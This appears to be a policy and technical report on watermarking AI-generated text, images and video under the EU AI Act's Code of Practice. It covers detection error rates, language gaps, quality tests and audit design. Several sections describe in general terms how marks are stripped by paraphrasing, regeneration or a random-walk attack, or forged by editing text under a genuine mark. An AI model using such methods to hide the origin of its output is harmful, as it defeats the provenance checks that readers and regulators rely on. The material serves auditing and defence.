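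An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot marks its text at all should therefore ask for long answers. Short answers can still be useful if the auditor combines their scores. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a watermark raises the average g-value from 0.50 to 0.51 over 30 rounds. In one reply of 100 tokens, that increase is about the size of the typical chance variation. In 40 such replies combined, it is about seven times the typical chance variation. However, this calculation needs the detector's scores, and Nemecek and colleagues report that public interfaces give only a verdict.

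Tokens also vary in size. Each company divides text into tokens in its own way, and some languages need more tokens per sentence than others. A paragraph of the same length could be above the threshold in one language and below it in another.

The Code may give companies a reason not to improve their text detectors. Signatories may restrict public access to a detector while its reliability is low, so a company that improves its detector loses its justification for the restriction. Delbianco and colleagues point out that a detector's reliability depends partly on choices the company makes in developing it.

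### Differences between languages

Measure 3.2 does not list language among the features that signatories must vary. The word "diversity" presumably includes it, but an auditor may have to ask for separate results for each language.

Nemecek and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, testing six watermarks on three open-weight models in eleven languages, with 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts for each combination. SynthID-Text was the most reliable of the six on the chat models, but its detection rate in the worst language was 42%, 78% or 79%, depending on the model.

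English did not always score highest. One watermark on Alibaba's Qwen model scored 82% in Hindi and 17% in English. No language did worst with every watermark and model, so an auditor cannot test only one "hard" language and assume the others are fine.

Much of the difference depended on how reliably the model answered in the language of the prompt. One chat model from the French company Mistral answered only 52% of Hindi prompts in Hindi, even without a watermark. In a small pilot, using a version of Qwen about ten times the size hardly changed detection in the worst language.

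The gaps tended to follow language families more than chance would explain. That pattern may be of limited use in Europe, because the eleven languages include only five of the EU's 24 official ones and none from the Slavic, Baltic or Finno-Ugric groups. OpenAI's test of all 24 doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, since its best result was in Spanish and its worst in Romanian, both Romance languages.

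Researchers disagree about why detection works better in some languages. *TextSeal* (2026) reports strong detection in Arabic and Chinese but only 51% in Japanese, and suggests that Arabic and Chinese offer more entropy per token. *MirrorMark* (2026) reports less entropy in Chinese than in English or Russian, and found that a threshold set on English texts did not carry over to Chinese. The studies used different models, which may explain the conflict. Either way, a provider should calibrate its detector separately for each language.

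Strengthening the watermark in a language where detection is weak may reduce text quality more than it does in English. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested a method that has a model reword finished text to add the watermark. Strong detection in Spanish, French and Russian required a larger loss of meaning than in English, although the tool that measured meaning may work better in English.

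Marks that consist of substituted or invisible characters don't depend on a model's tokens, but they still work unevenly across languages. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such marks in 40 language varieties and found that the amount of hidden data each character could carry varied 3.3-fold. The writing system explained 96% of the variation. Among languages that use the Latin alphabet, there was no detectable gap between those with many digital resources and those with few. In the EU, the variation therefore mainly affects Greek and Bulgarian, which use other alphabets.

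Standard tests rarely report results by language or group of people. *Who Gets Flagged?* reviewed the main benchmarks for text, image, audio and video watermarks and found only one, for audio, that did.

### Text that a person wrote and a model edited

The usual false-positive rate covers text with no watermark at all. An essay that a person wrote and a chatbot then revised is partly watermarked, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such text.

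Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could leave an AI signature in them. The risk depends on the task, because only words that Claude chooses carry the watermark. According to Anthropic, a proofread text contains few such words, perhaps too few for the detector to find the watermark. A translation carries the watermark throughout, since Claude chooses every word.

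A positive answer from a detector doesn't show that the provider had a duty to mark the text, or that a machine wrote the original. For example, the European Commission doesn't require a mark on a translation, but Claude's translation of a person's article will carry one.

The opposite problem arises when someone pastes a few AI-written paragraphs into a longer document. Suppose 200 tokens of an 800-token article are marked, again with a watermark that raises the average g-value from 0.50 to 0.51. The average over the whole article rises only to 0.5025, an increase of about 0.8 times the typical chance variation. In the 200 marked tokens alone, the increase is about 1.5 times the typical chance variation for that length, so the detector is more likely to find the mark if it tests that passage separately.

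*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) treats finding the parts of an edited text that still carry a watermark as a separate task from testing the text as a whole, which is all earlier work did. Google's *SynthID Detector* can highlight the parts of an item that are more likely to carry its watermark, and the Code allows signatories to report the location or proportion of AI content. Testing many passages creates more chances for a false alarm, so flagging a single paragraph requires a stricter threshold than flagging a whole document.

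An auditor who tests marking should limit the main sample to replies that the chatbot wrote from scratch. Complaints about individual documents are harder to assess, because the person complaining may not know how much of the text a model wrote.

### Images, audio and video

Files can give much stronger evidence than text, because many carry signed metadata. A valid signature almost never appears by chance, so base rates hardly matter, although someone with a stolen certificate can still forge one. Image watermark detectors, like those for text, give statistical answers. Under the Code, signatories should indicate, where technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. An auditor should record the technique.

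*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) checked images posted on X for OpenAI's SynthID watermark. The check flagged 36 of the AI-generated images and none of the others. Most of the AI-generated images had no such watermark because OpenAI was still introducing it. The low detection rate is therefore weak evidence of the detector's quality, and a negative answer did not mean that an image was genuine.

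The absence of false flags is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on how many genuine images were tested. With 300, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as about 1%, and at that rate a platform that checked a million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 10,000.

Negative results from these tools are also weak evidence. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*, which introduced the company's public image checker, treated a missing signal as inconclusive. OpenAI now gives a similar warning for its file-checking service, where "not detected" means only that the tool found no supported signal.

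Video needs separate results for the pictures and the sound, since the EU rule requires marks on both. Detecting a watermark in an AI-generated soundtrack gives no information about the images, which may come from an ordinary camera or another company's unmarked generator.

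## How robust must a mark be, when marks can be removed?

Detector error rates usually describe content that has not been altered since the provider generated it. In practice, people crop images, upload them or rewrite essays, and some want to remove the mark. Article 50 requires marking to be robust as far as technically feasible, and Measure 3.3 of the Code sets out what signatories have promised.

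### What the Code asks for

Marking and detection together must keep their intended performance after common alterations and attacks, as far as is feasible and the state of the art allows. Under this general promise, Bontcheva and colleagues treat alterations and attacks differently. Signatories must ensure that their solutions "are robust to typical processing operations", but for attacks they must ensure that robustness "is assessed". An auditor can therefore expect good results after ordinary processing and, for attacks, at least a proper test and its results, even if those are poor. Poor results may still be a breach if better marks are available, because the general promise also covers attacks.

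| What happens to the mark | Examples in the Code | What a signatory has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processing | Compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, pitch shifting, synonym swaps, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, printing and scanning | The detector still works about as well as intended, as far as feasible |
| Deliberate removal | Removal attacks, and regeneration, in which another AI model redraws or rewrites the item | The company chose plausible threats, tested against them and measured the results |
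| Forged or altered marks | Copying a mark, or changing one to misrepresent where the content came from | The detector can tell whether someone has tampered with the mark |

Oddly, the Code lists paraphrasing as ordinary processing, although most researchers treat it as a removal attack. Its measure of resistance to malicious behaviour is whether the detector can verify a mark's integrity. That makes sense for forgery, but a removed mark leaves nothing to verify. Signatories must also use the reliability metrics here, so an auditor can ask for the true-positive rate after each attack.

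The measure does not specify how severe the tests must be, so a provider that tested only mild compression could arguably say it had tested compression. Signatories also choose which attacks to consider, so they can choose weak ones.

### Metadata that disappears on upload

A screenshot, one of the simplest tests on the list, removes signed metadata because it creates a new file. Social networks can also remove it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this on 21 September 2026 by asking ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool made both, so the researchers had 17 files, which they examined with a metadata viewer, the Content Credentials checker, and OpenAI's and Google's detectors. Fifteen files had a machine-readable signal, and the other two had only a visible watermark.

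They then posted the files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube. They downloaded the posts where the platform allowed it and repeated the checks. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's detectors can read. These are presumably SynthID watermarks, since those are in the content itself. Only three of the ten tools had a SynthID watermark. For six of the others, the checks had found only metadata, so many of their files probably reached viewers with no readable mark.

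The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-generated: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube. A missing label isn't evidence against the provider. TikTok labelled neither of OpenAI's files, although OpenAI had given each one signed metadata and a watermark.

Article 50 does not oblige platforms to keep providers' marks. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve them, and the Code does the same for signatories that run platforms. Providers therefore have to plan for marks being lost, and rely on the watermark to keep a picture identifiable once it is online. An auditor can easily test this by posting a freshly marked picture, downloading it, and running the provider's watermark detector on the copy.

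Measure 1.2 requires signatories to try to keep existing metadata marks on material that users feed into their systems, to forbid deliberate tampering with metadata marks in their terms of use, and not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat marking. For open-source systems, a warning in the documentation can replace the terms-of-use ban. To check the first duty, an auditor can give an image tool a picture with valid Content Credentials, ask for a small edit, and see whether the result still records that the original came from AI.

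### Images: what survives and what doesn't

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of image watermarks to date. It tested 32 watermarks against 34 ways of altering or erasing them, on 1,000 images from each of two collections, with the detectors set for a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Many modern watermarks remained detectable after moderate JPEG compression, blurring, brightness changes and small crops.

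Rotation was much harder to withstand. Many otherwise strong watermarks failed when the image was rotated by anything other than a right angle, because the signal was no longer in the position the decoder reads. The Code lists rotation as ordinary processing, and people often straighten tilted pictures. Several methods in the comparison withstand rotation, and a separate add-on can realign images for other watermarks, so a provider would struggle to argue that handling rotation is infeasible.

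Regeneration did the most damage. When another model redraws an image, it replaces most of the fine detail that carries the watermark. Watermarks added to a finished image were especially vulnerable. Some watermarks added during generation, by shaping the random noise the image model starts from, held up much better. A company that runs its own image model can choose that kind, but an app developer who buys finished images depends on what the supplier has built in.

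Abud and colleagues also tested what happens when a second watermark is added on top of the first. This will be common now that the law requires every provider to mark its output, because people edit one company's pictures with another company's tools. Watermarks from different methods mostly coexisted. Applying the same method twice usually erased the first mark, unless the method used secret keys and the second key was different. Two firms that use the same open-source watermark without keys could therefore overwrite each other's marks. The picture would still be detected as AI-generated, but it would carry the wrong company's identifier.

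These experiments used automated attacks. *A technical report on "erasing the invisible"* describes what skilled people can do. At NeurIPS 2024, a leading AI conference, 298 teams made 2,722 attempts to remove image watermarks in a competition with two tracks, one giving teams partial knowledge of the watermarking method and the other none. The top five teams in each track removed the mark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping high visual quality. People checked the final rankings. An ordinary user won't match that, but a determined group could, and it could then put its method into software that anyone can use.

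Newer designs have higher reported detection rates. The image watermark in *SERUM* (2026) was still detectable in more than 99% of images after four milder removal attacks, in 91% and 88.5% after two stronger ones, and in 58% after the harshest. Its designers ran these tests themselves, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is a hundred times the rate in the comparison by Abud and colleagues, so the two sets of results can't be ranked against each other.

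None of this applies to sound. A voice generator's mark has to survive pitch shifting, time stretching and re-recording from a loudspeaker, all of which the Code lists.

### Text that someone rewrites

Free-form text has no second layer to fall back on, and its watermark is weaker to begin with. *VOW* (2026) tested several text watermarks against two kinds of rewriting. Replacing words with synonyms weakened detection somewhat. Paraphrasing with a chat model, either GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, weakened it far more, and no watermark remained reliably detectable. The paper's own scheme was detected in fewer than 10% of paraphrased texts at every setting. Longer texts did not restore reliable detection, and for one scheme they reduced it further. Once the signal is gone, extra length only adds to the statistical evidence that the text has no mark.

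*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested paraphrasing only on texts in which a detector had already found the mark. With two green-list watermarks, every text lost its mark. With an open-source configuration of SynthID-Text, 58 of 59 did, leaving about 2% detectable. Even before paraphrasing, that configuration had detected only about 20% of the marked texts, and it may differ from what Google runs in Gemini. An earlier test cited in the paper found that SynthID-Text detection was about 50% after one paraphrasing tool and 23% after translation. The difference between 2% and 50% is probably largely due to how thoroughly each tool rewrites, so a claim that a mark "survives paraphrasing" means little unless the provider names the tool and its settings.

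The Code lists paraphrasing among the ordinary operations that a mark should survive, but only "to the extent technically feasible". Nobody can yet make a text watermark that survives a full paraphrase, so failing to do so is not a breach today, though a provider that claimed its watermark could survive one would have to justify the claim. It is possible, however, to work out how much light editing a watermark should withstand.

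### How much editing a text watermark can take

Delbianco and colleagues derive a rule for the simplest kind of editing, in which someone replaces scattered words. Let *d* be the probability that the editor replaces each token, and let *h* be the number of preceding tokens used in the seed (four in SynthID-Text).

To compute the score at one position, the detector needs the token there and the *h* tokens before it, all as the model wrote them. Each has survived with probability 1 − *d*. If the replacements are independent, the chance that all *h* + 1 have survived is:

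Share of the signal that survives = (1 − *d*)^(*h* + 1)

If a token or any of the earlier tokens used to compute its seed has changed, the detector computes the wrong seed or looks up the wrong token. The result at that position is then random, so it adds noise but no signal.

With *h* = 4, editing one token in ten (*d* = 0.1) leaves 0.9^5, or about 59%, of the signal. If the watermark had raised the average g-value from 0.50 to 0.51, the edited text would average about 0.506.

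The effect on the length of text needed for detection is larger. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the text's length, so a signal half as strong needs a text four times as long. In general, the required length is proportional to one over the square of the share of the signal that survives. If 59% survives, the text needs to be 1/0.59², or about 2.9, times as long.

| Share of tokens replaced | Signal that survives | Length needed, if 200 tokens were enough before editing |
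|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 200 |
| 5% | 77% | about 330 |
| 10% | 59% | about 570 |
| 20% | 33% | about 1,860 |
| 30% | 17% | about 7,100 |

A user can't make an essay longer to suit the detector, so the loss shows up as missed marks. If a detector finds 80% of unedited marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, then by the same arithmetic it should find only about a third of them after 10% of the tokens change. Real products also seem to lose detections quickly. Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's watermark fell to 17% after 25% of words changed.

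The full formula for the length needed, with one score per token, is:

*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (4 × *ε*² × (1 − *d*)^(2(*h* + 1)))

Here *ε* is the amount by which the watermark raises the average score, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the normal-distribution values for the error rates the auditor accepts. For 1% false positives *z*₁ is 2.33, and for 5% missed marks *z*₂ is 1.64. At these error rates and *ε* = 0.05, detection takes about 1,580 tokens of unedited text, or about 4,500 tokens if 10% of them have been replaced.

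If 59% of positions keep their signal, the text must be about 2.9 times as long to compensate, because the detector doesn't know which positions survived and the damaged ones dilute its average. The required length grows with one over the square of the surviving share. A provider could easily use one over the share instead and make the text only 1.7 times as long, which would be enough only if the detector could leave out the damaged positions. For the same text, this mistake gives a tolerable editing rate of 2*d* − *d*² where the true rate is *d*, which is nearly double when *d* is small.

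Delbianco and colleagues checked this in their simulation, requiring 95% detection at 1% false positives. With 4,000 tokens, an auditor using the naive rule would have certified that the watermark tolerates replacement of 36% of them, when the true limit was 20%. With 1,000 tokens, the true limit was about 8%. At the lengths they tried, the naive rule overstated the limit by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0. Text with less entropy had to be about four times as long to tolerate the same share of replacements.

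The rule applies only to an editor who doesn't know the key, replaces tokens independently of one another, and neither adds nor deletes any. Rewriting a single paragraph damages the mark much less than making the same number of changes throughout the text. In a text of 1,000 tokens, replacing one block of 100 spoils those positions and the next four, so almost 90% of the signal survives, compared with 59% when the 100 replacements are scattered. The rule doesn't cover paraphrase or translation, so a provider has to measure their effects.

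It still lets an auditor quickly check a provider's paperwork. If a company with a four-token window says that its 500-token texts tolerate 30% scattered replacement, the auditor should ask for the data, because the watermark would have to be extraordinarily strong. A shorter window improves tolerance, and with one preceding token 81% of the signal survives a 10% edit. But a shorter window also makes the same seeds recur more often, so the pattern is easier for an outsider to learn and forge.

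### Two theoretical limits

Can better engineering solve this? Two results set limits on the answer, and providers will probably cite both.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that an efficient attacker with two tools can remove any watermark from a text without a loss of quality. One tool judges whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. The other makes small random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many repetitions, can lead from one good answer to practically any other. The attacker repeatedly makes a small change and keeps it if the answer is still good, until the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers. Hardly any of those carry the mark, so a detector with few false positives will rarely flag the result.

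The theorem assumes the attacker has both tools. An attacker who can't tell a good legal memo from a bad one lacks the first, and one with only a few minutes may not get far enough with the second. The theorem also covers only attackers who go to this trouble, so it implies nothing about whether a mark survives cropping or a 10% edit. Delbianco and colleagues likewise read it as ruling out a universal guarantee but leaving open whether any particular watermark is useful.

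The other result, from Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), concerns any detector that tries to tell two sources apart, such as human and machine writing. It uses the total variation distance between the sources, the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same set of texts. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For a distance *V*, the best possible AUROC is:

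AUROC ≤ ½ + *V* − *V*²/2

At *V* = 0.9 the ceiling is 0.995, which is nearly perfect. At *V* = 0.1 it is 0.595, not much better than guessing. At any fixed threshold, the true-positive rate also can't exceed the false-positive rate by more than *V*. With *V* = 0.1 and a 1% false-positive rate, no detector can have a true-positive rate above 11%.

The bound constrains tools that guess from style. A watermark increases *V* for a detector that has the key, and *V* grows with the length of the text. Editing reduces *V* again, and the need to preserve quality limits how much the provider can raise it. The bound therefore applies to a watermark only after someone has altered the text enough, and how much alteration is enough has to be measured.

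Article 50 still imposes a meaningful duty despite these two results, because it requires marks to be robust only as far as feasible, and most marked content is never attacked in the way Zhang and colleagues describe. But the results mean that an authority can't reasonably insist on an unremovable text watermark, and that a company advertising one is overselling.

### Forged marks

Souverain describes forging and removal as symmetrical risks, since a forger takes the mark without the model's output and a remover takes the output without the mark. Forgery doesn't show that a provider failed to mark its output, but it damages the other half of the duty because people can no longer rely on the mark to identify where content came from. Providers measure false-positive rates on innocent content, so those rates don't include forgeries.

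A forger can put a mark on content that the provider's system never made, or keep a genuine mark and change the content underneath. Robust text watermarks make the second kind of forgery easy. Suppose a chatbot writes a 500-token leaflet that calls a medicine safe, and someone changes "safe" to "unsafe". With a four-token window, this disrupts the mark in at most five positions, or 1% of the text, so the detector will still find it. The better a watermark survives editing, the more false statements a forger can add under a genuine mark. The Code asks for both robustness and integrity, but these conflict for free-form text.

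Image watermarks have a similar weakness. Abud and colleagues note that most neural watermarks added to finished images use no key. Anyone with the encoder can then presumably add the mark to a genuine photograph, and a provider that relies on such a watermark will struggle to show that its detector can spot the forgery.

Signed metadata handles changed content much better, since altering the protected data breaks the signature. However, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the C2PA specifications make only two security claims. Checking software can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a set of positions that the hash skips. Changes inside that range go unnoticed. The paper argues that a sound system would protect every bit of the file, including metadata that isn't part of C2PA. Auditors should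 therefore not assume that a valid signature covers the other information in the file. Young and colleagues also note that anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto a picture, which may mislead people even though software ignores the logo.

The useful evidence for an audit is a set of forged and altered items and the share of them that the provider's detector rejected. If a file has both a watermark and a signed record, the provider should also state what its detector reports when the two conflict, for instance when a photograph has an AI watermark but its signed record lists a camera as the source.

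### What a fair test would look like

A robustness test is only useful if another laboratory can repeat it, so the provider or the authority has to name each alteration and state how severe it was. The settings below are examples, because the Code doesn't specify any.

| Content | Alteration | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Recompression | Quality setting, for example 90, 70 and 50 |
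| Image | Rotation | Angle, for example 2 and 10 degrees |
| Image or video | Upload and download | Platform, date and file type |
| Audio | Playback and recording | Loudspeaker, microphone and distance |
| Text | Replaced words | Share of tokens, for example 5%, 10% and 20%, and whether the changes are scattered or in one block |
| Text | Paraphrase or translation cycle | The model and version, its instructions and the languages |

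Error rates must also stay fixed, and published results go wrong here most often. A test that alters only marked content can make a useless detector look excellent. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) reports that, after paraphrasing, one existing detector flagged practically all marked texts of 200 tokens, but also at least 58% of the unmarked ones. At 500 tokens, it flagged more than 86% of the unmarked texts.

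Smaller errors of this kind are easy to miss. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* found that its SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 human texts (5.4%) after paraphrasing. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) states that its 1% and 5% false-positive rates hold only for unaltered English text, because paraphrasing or translation may change how unmarked text scores. Testers therefore have to alter the unmarked items in the same ways as the marked ones and report the false-positive rate for each alteration.

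The number of unmarked items also affects how reliable a detection threshold is. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set thresholds for several image detectors from 100 unmarked images, aiming for 1% false positives. On 500 fresh images, five of the methods had false positive rates between 1.7% and 3.4%. Auditors can address this by setting the threshold on one batch and confirming it on another, with several hundred images or more in each. Confirming a rate as low as the 0.01% in the comparison by Abud and colleagues would take about 30,000 unmarked images with no false positives, so researchers usually calculate such thresholds from theory. An auditor can accept that for a first comparison, but someone should check the theory's assumption that unmarked images behave like coin tosses on real images.

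Under those conditions, an auditor can set something like a pass threshold for ordinary processing. The provider states its intended performance before the test, and large drops under everyday changes need an explanation. An image watermark that disappears after a normal upload or a two-degree rotation has failed, because available methods survive both. A text watermark that weakens after light editing about as fast as the edit-survival rule predicts has done what its design allows, and the auditor then asks whether a shorter window or a stronger signal was a reasonable alternative.

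Removal attacks need a different standard. The provider should run them and publish the results in general terms, without details that would help others repeat the attacks. The auditor then compares those results with what accepted methods achieve under the same attack and at the same false-positive rate. If an image provider's mark survives mild regeneration in 20% of cases while established alternatives survive in more than 90%, the provider should have to explain the gap. *SERUM* alone wouldn't be enough to show that a provider has fallen short, since the Commission doesn't expect companies to adopt experimental research. For fully paraphrased text, a detection rate near zero is roughly the state of the art, so an auditor who called it a breach would be asking for something no provider can currently supply.

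## Does marking lower quality, and does that excuse a provider?

A provider could make a text watermark survive more editing by biasing the model's word choices more strongly, but it may object that this would make the text worse. In August 2026, many Claude users raised the same objection to a watermark of ordinary strength, so auditors should expect providers to cite quality as the reason for a weak watermark or for having none.

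### The August 2026 dispute

Anthropic disclosed its text watermark by updating its help pages, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg took as a sign that the watermark was for legal compliance rather than a new feature. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) covered the change on 11 August. The watermark would apply to new models worldwide, not only in the EU, with no way to opt out.

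Within days, thousands of people were arguing about it online. Nemecek and colleagues reduce the objections to four claims: the watermark makes the output worse, especially code; it secretly identifies users; it is easy to remove and therefore useless; and nobody can escape it. The last two contradict each other. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and a tool that promised to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements in a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, small businesses and Reddit users also complained that Anthropic was going further than the AI Act requires.

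Anthropic answered on 14 August that the watermark had no practical effect on quality and that readers could not notice it. It said internal tests had shown no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gave no figures. It also said that the watermark added no hidden characters or extra tokens, that nobody could trace it to a person or a chat, and that it would probably survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

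The people behind the EU rules agreed with the company. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises interviews in which Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with the major providers. Another co-chair and a Commission spokesperson agreed. They were defending their own rule, so their statements add little to the published tests. The Code justifies the threshold by how reliably detectors work at that length.

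### How the main providers mark text now

Three large providers have since settled on different arrangements.

| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Where | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 listed Claude models, in its own products and through the big cloud services | Worldwide | A version of SynthID-Text |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, for eligible users | EU by default; API customers anywhere can switch it on for some models | textGrain, its own method |
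| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Not limited to the EU | SynthID-Text |

By early December Anthropic had extended the watermark to models as old as Opus 3. OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier, but in 2024 it explained why it hadn't released it, and it announced textGrain only on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and Rijo quotes the company as wanting room to learn from real use before it marks text elsewhere.

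Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI's rollout suggests that a regional limit is possible, though it might miss some text meant for readers in the region, such as text written in Zurich for readers in Munich.

### Two kinds of text watermark

Whether a watermark can lower a text's quality depends first on whether it changes the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "mild" an 80% chance of being the next word and "cold" a 20% chance.

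Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced the green-list method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* and reported a negligible effect on quality. The software adds a fixed amount to the raw score of every green token. If it adds 2, a green token's weight is multiplied by *e*², or about 7.4. The chance of "cold" then rises to 65% when "cold" is green and "mild" is red, and falls to 3% when the colours are reversed.

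SynthID-Text's non-distorting setting uses the knockout tournament instead. In a single round, it draws two candidates, and each draw has an 80% chance of being "mild" and a 20% chance of being "cold". If only "cold" has a g-value of 1, it loses only when both draws are "mild", which happens 64% of the time. If only "mild" has a g-value of 1, "cold" wins only when both draws are "cold", which happens 4% of the time.

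| Word the key favours at this step | Chance of "cold" with a green list | Chance of "cold" with one tournament round |
|---|---|---|
| Only "cold" | 65% | 36% |
| Only "mild" | 3% | 4% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Average, if the four cases are equally likely | 27% | 20% |

With the green list, the model picks "cold" too often, and over a long text it favours words it would otherwise have used less. Researchers usually measure this as a modest rise in perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts the text. With the tournament, the average probability of "cold" is still exactly 20%. In practice, the effect on vocabulary is limited in both cases. According to Google's documentation, SynthID-Text runs after the filters that remove unlikely tokens, so it chooses only among the tokens that remain.

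The tournament still reduces variety across answers. The key and the preceding four tokens fix the row of the table, so the same row applies every time someone asks the same question and the answer reaches the same point. Two unmarked answers would agree on the word here 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With one tournament round, the average over the four rows is 71%, and more rounds push it higher. In the extreme case, a method called Gumbel-max, the key determines the word completely, so identical prompts tend to produce identical outputs. A tester who reads one answer at a time will never notice the lost variety, but a user who asks for a café name on ten different days might. Providers can reduce the problem by varying the seed.

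OpenAI's textGrain tries to protect variety directly. It has an entropy budget, which caps the share of the model's choice at each step that the key may control and leaves the rest to ordinary chance. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out what this costs. They consider a text of *n* tokens in which a share of about *n*^(−*p*) of the positions still carries the mark after editing, and in which the model's chance of departing from its favourite word is about *n*^(−*q*). For long texts, detection is possible only if:

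textGrain: *p* + *q* < ½

Gumbel-max: 2*p* + *q* < 1

The two limits are the same if the model has plenty of choice (*q* = 0), but differ when the text is predictable. For unedited text (*p* = 0) of 10,000 tokens, and ignoring constants, textGrain needs the model to have a real alternative at roughly one step in 100, while Gumbel-max needs only one in 10,000. The result assumes that certain settings of textGrain stay fixed as the text grows. It fits OpenAI's finding, which Rijo reports, that detection was about 95% for 400-token passages on psychology and "substantially lower" for mathematics.

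OpenAI also said that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it published no figures for that comparison. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy watermark that preserves as much of the model's randomness as textGrain does and remains detectable in some cases where textGrain is not. A provider therefore can't claim that protecting variety must reduce detectability this much, but it can fairly reply that a toy scheme in a mathematics paper is not accepted good practice.

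### What the quality tests found

In the largest test, Google served watermarked text to part of Gemini's traffic, compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

With that many responses, a general fall in quality would probably have shown up. But Google ran the test itself and reported only totals, which can hide a problem in one kind of work. If 1% of the responses were legal drafts and approval of those fell by five points, the overall rate would fall by only 0.05 points. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google tested only the non-distorting setting, which is mathematically guaranteed to preserve the quality of single responses. So the experiment mostly checked that Google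 had implemented that setting correctly.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday then ran the comparison that outsiders could not run on Claude or Gemini. They took the open-source SynthID-Text, in the same non-distorting setting, and two open-weight chat models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions in three versions, or arms:

- with the watermark
- without it, from the same random seed
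- without it, from a different seed.

The third arm is a control for the ordinary variation between runs of a chatbot, which a tester might otherwise blame on the watermark. The models also wrote programs for 364 standard coding problems, ten attempts at each, in the same three arms.

Before the runs, the researchers set limits on how much results could differ and still count as equivalent. Perplexity could differ by up to 5% in either direction, and the share of programs that passed their tests could differ by up to five percentage points. Another AI model also judged pairs blind, twice with the order reversed, and the win rate had to fall between 0.45 and 0.55.

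| Result | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's win rate for watermarked text | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Programs that passed, with and without the watermark | 61.8% and 61.4% | 60.7% and 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
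| AUROC on full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC on full-length code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the seed did, and on Llama it had less effect. The confidence intervals also stayed within the preset bounds, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. However, the judge rated most pairs as ties, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect small faults, and all the prompts were in English.

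The result is less clear for Llama on code, where a loss of 3.1 points over 3,640 programs means roughly 113 extra failures. The interval excluded zero and ran slightly past the five-point bound, so the experiment did not establish equivalence by the researchers' own rule. At least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so the rest lost more than four points on average.

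A method that leaves the probabilities unchanged on average might still break programs because the average runs over many keys, while a test with one fixed set of keys repeats the same nudges in all ten attempts at a problem. Llama may have had unlucky keys, and repeating the test with several sets would show whether it did. Nemecek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a green-list watermark applied to every token clearly lowered the share of working programs. In that study, limiting the watermark to steps where the model had a real choice of token recovered most of the loss.

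The same paper treats code as covered by the marking duty, whereas the European Commission's Guidelines leave source code outside it. Under the Guidelines' interpretation, near-chance detection on code is not a breach. A loss of correctness in code also doesn't excuse a provider for leaving essays unmarked, because the provider can leave only the code unmarked. OpenAI's watermark nevertheless covers code as well as text, according to Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Anthropic says it does not apply its watermark where code needs an exact term, but may use it for arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments.

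These results come from two small models. A watermark may lower quality less in larger models, which tend to put more probability on their top choices for the next word. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), an independent study, also concluded that marking text does not significantly lower its quality.

### Images and audio

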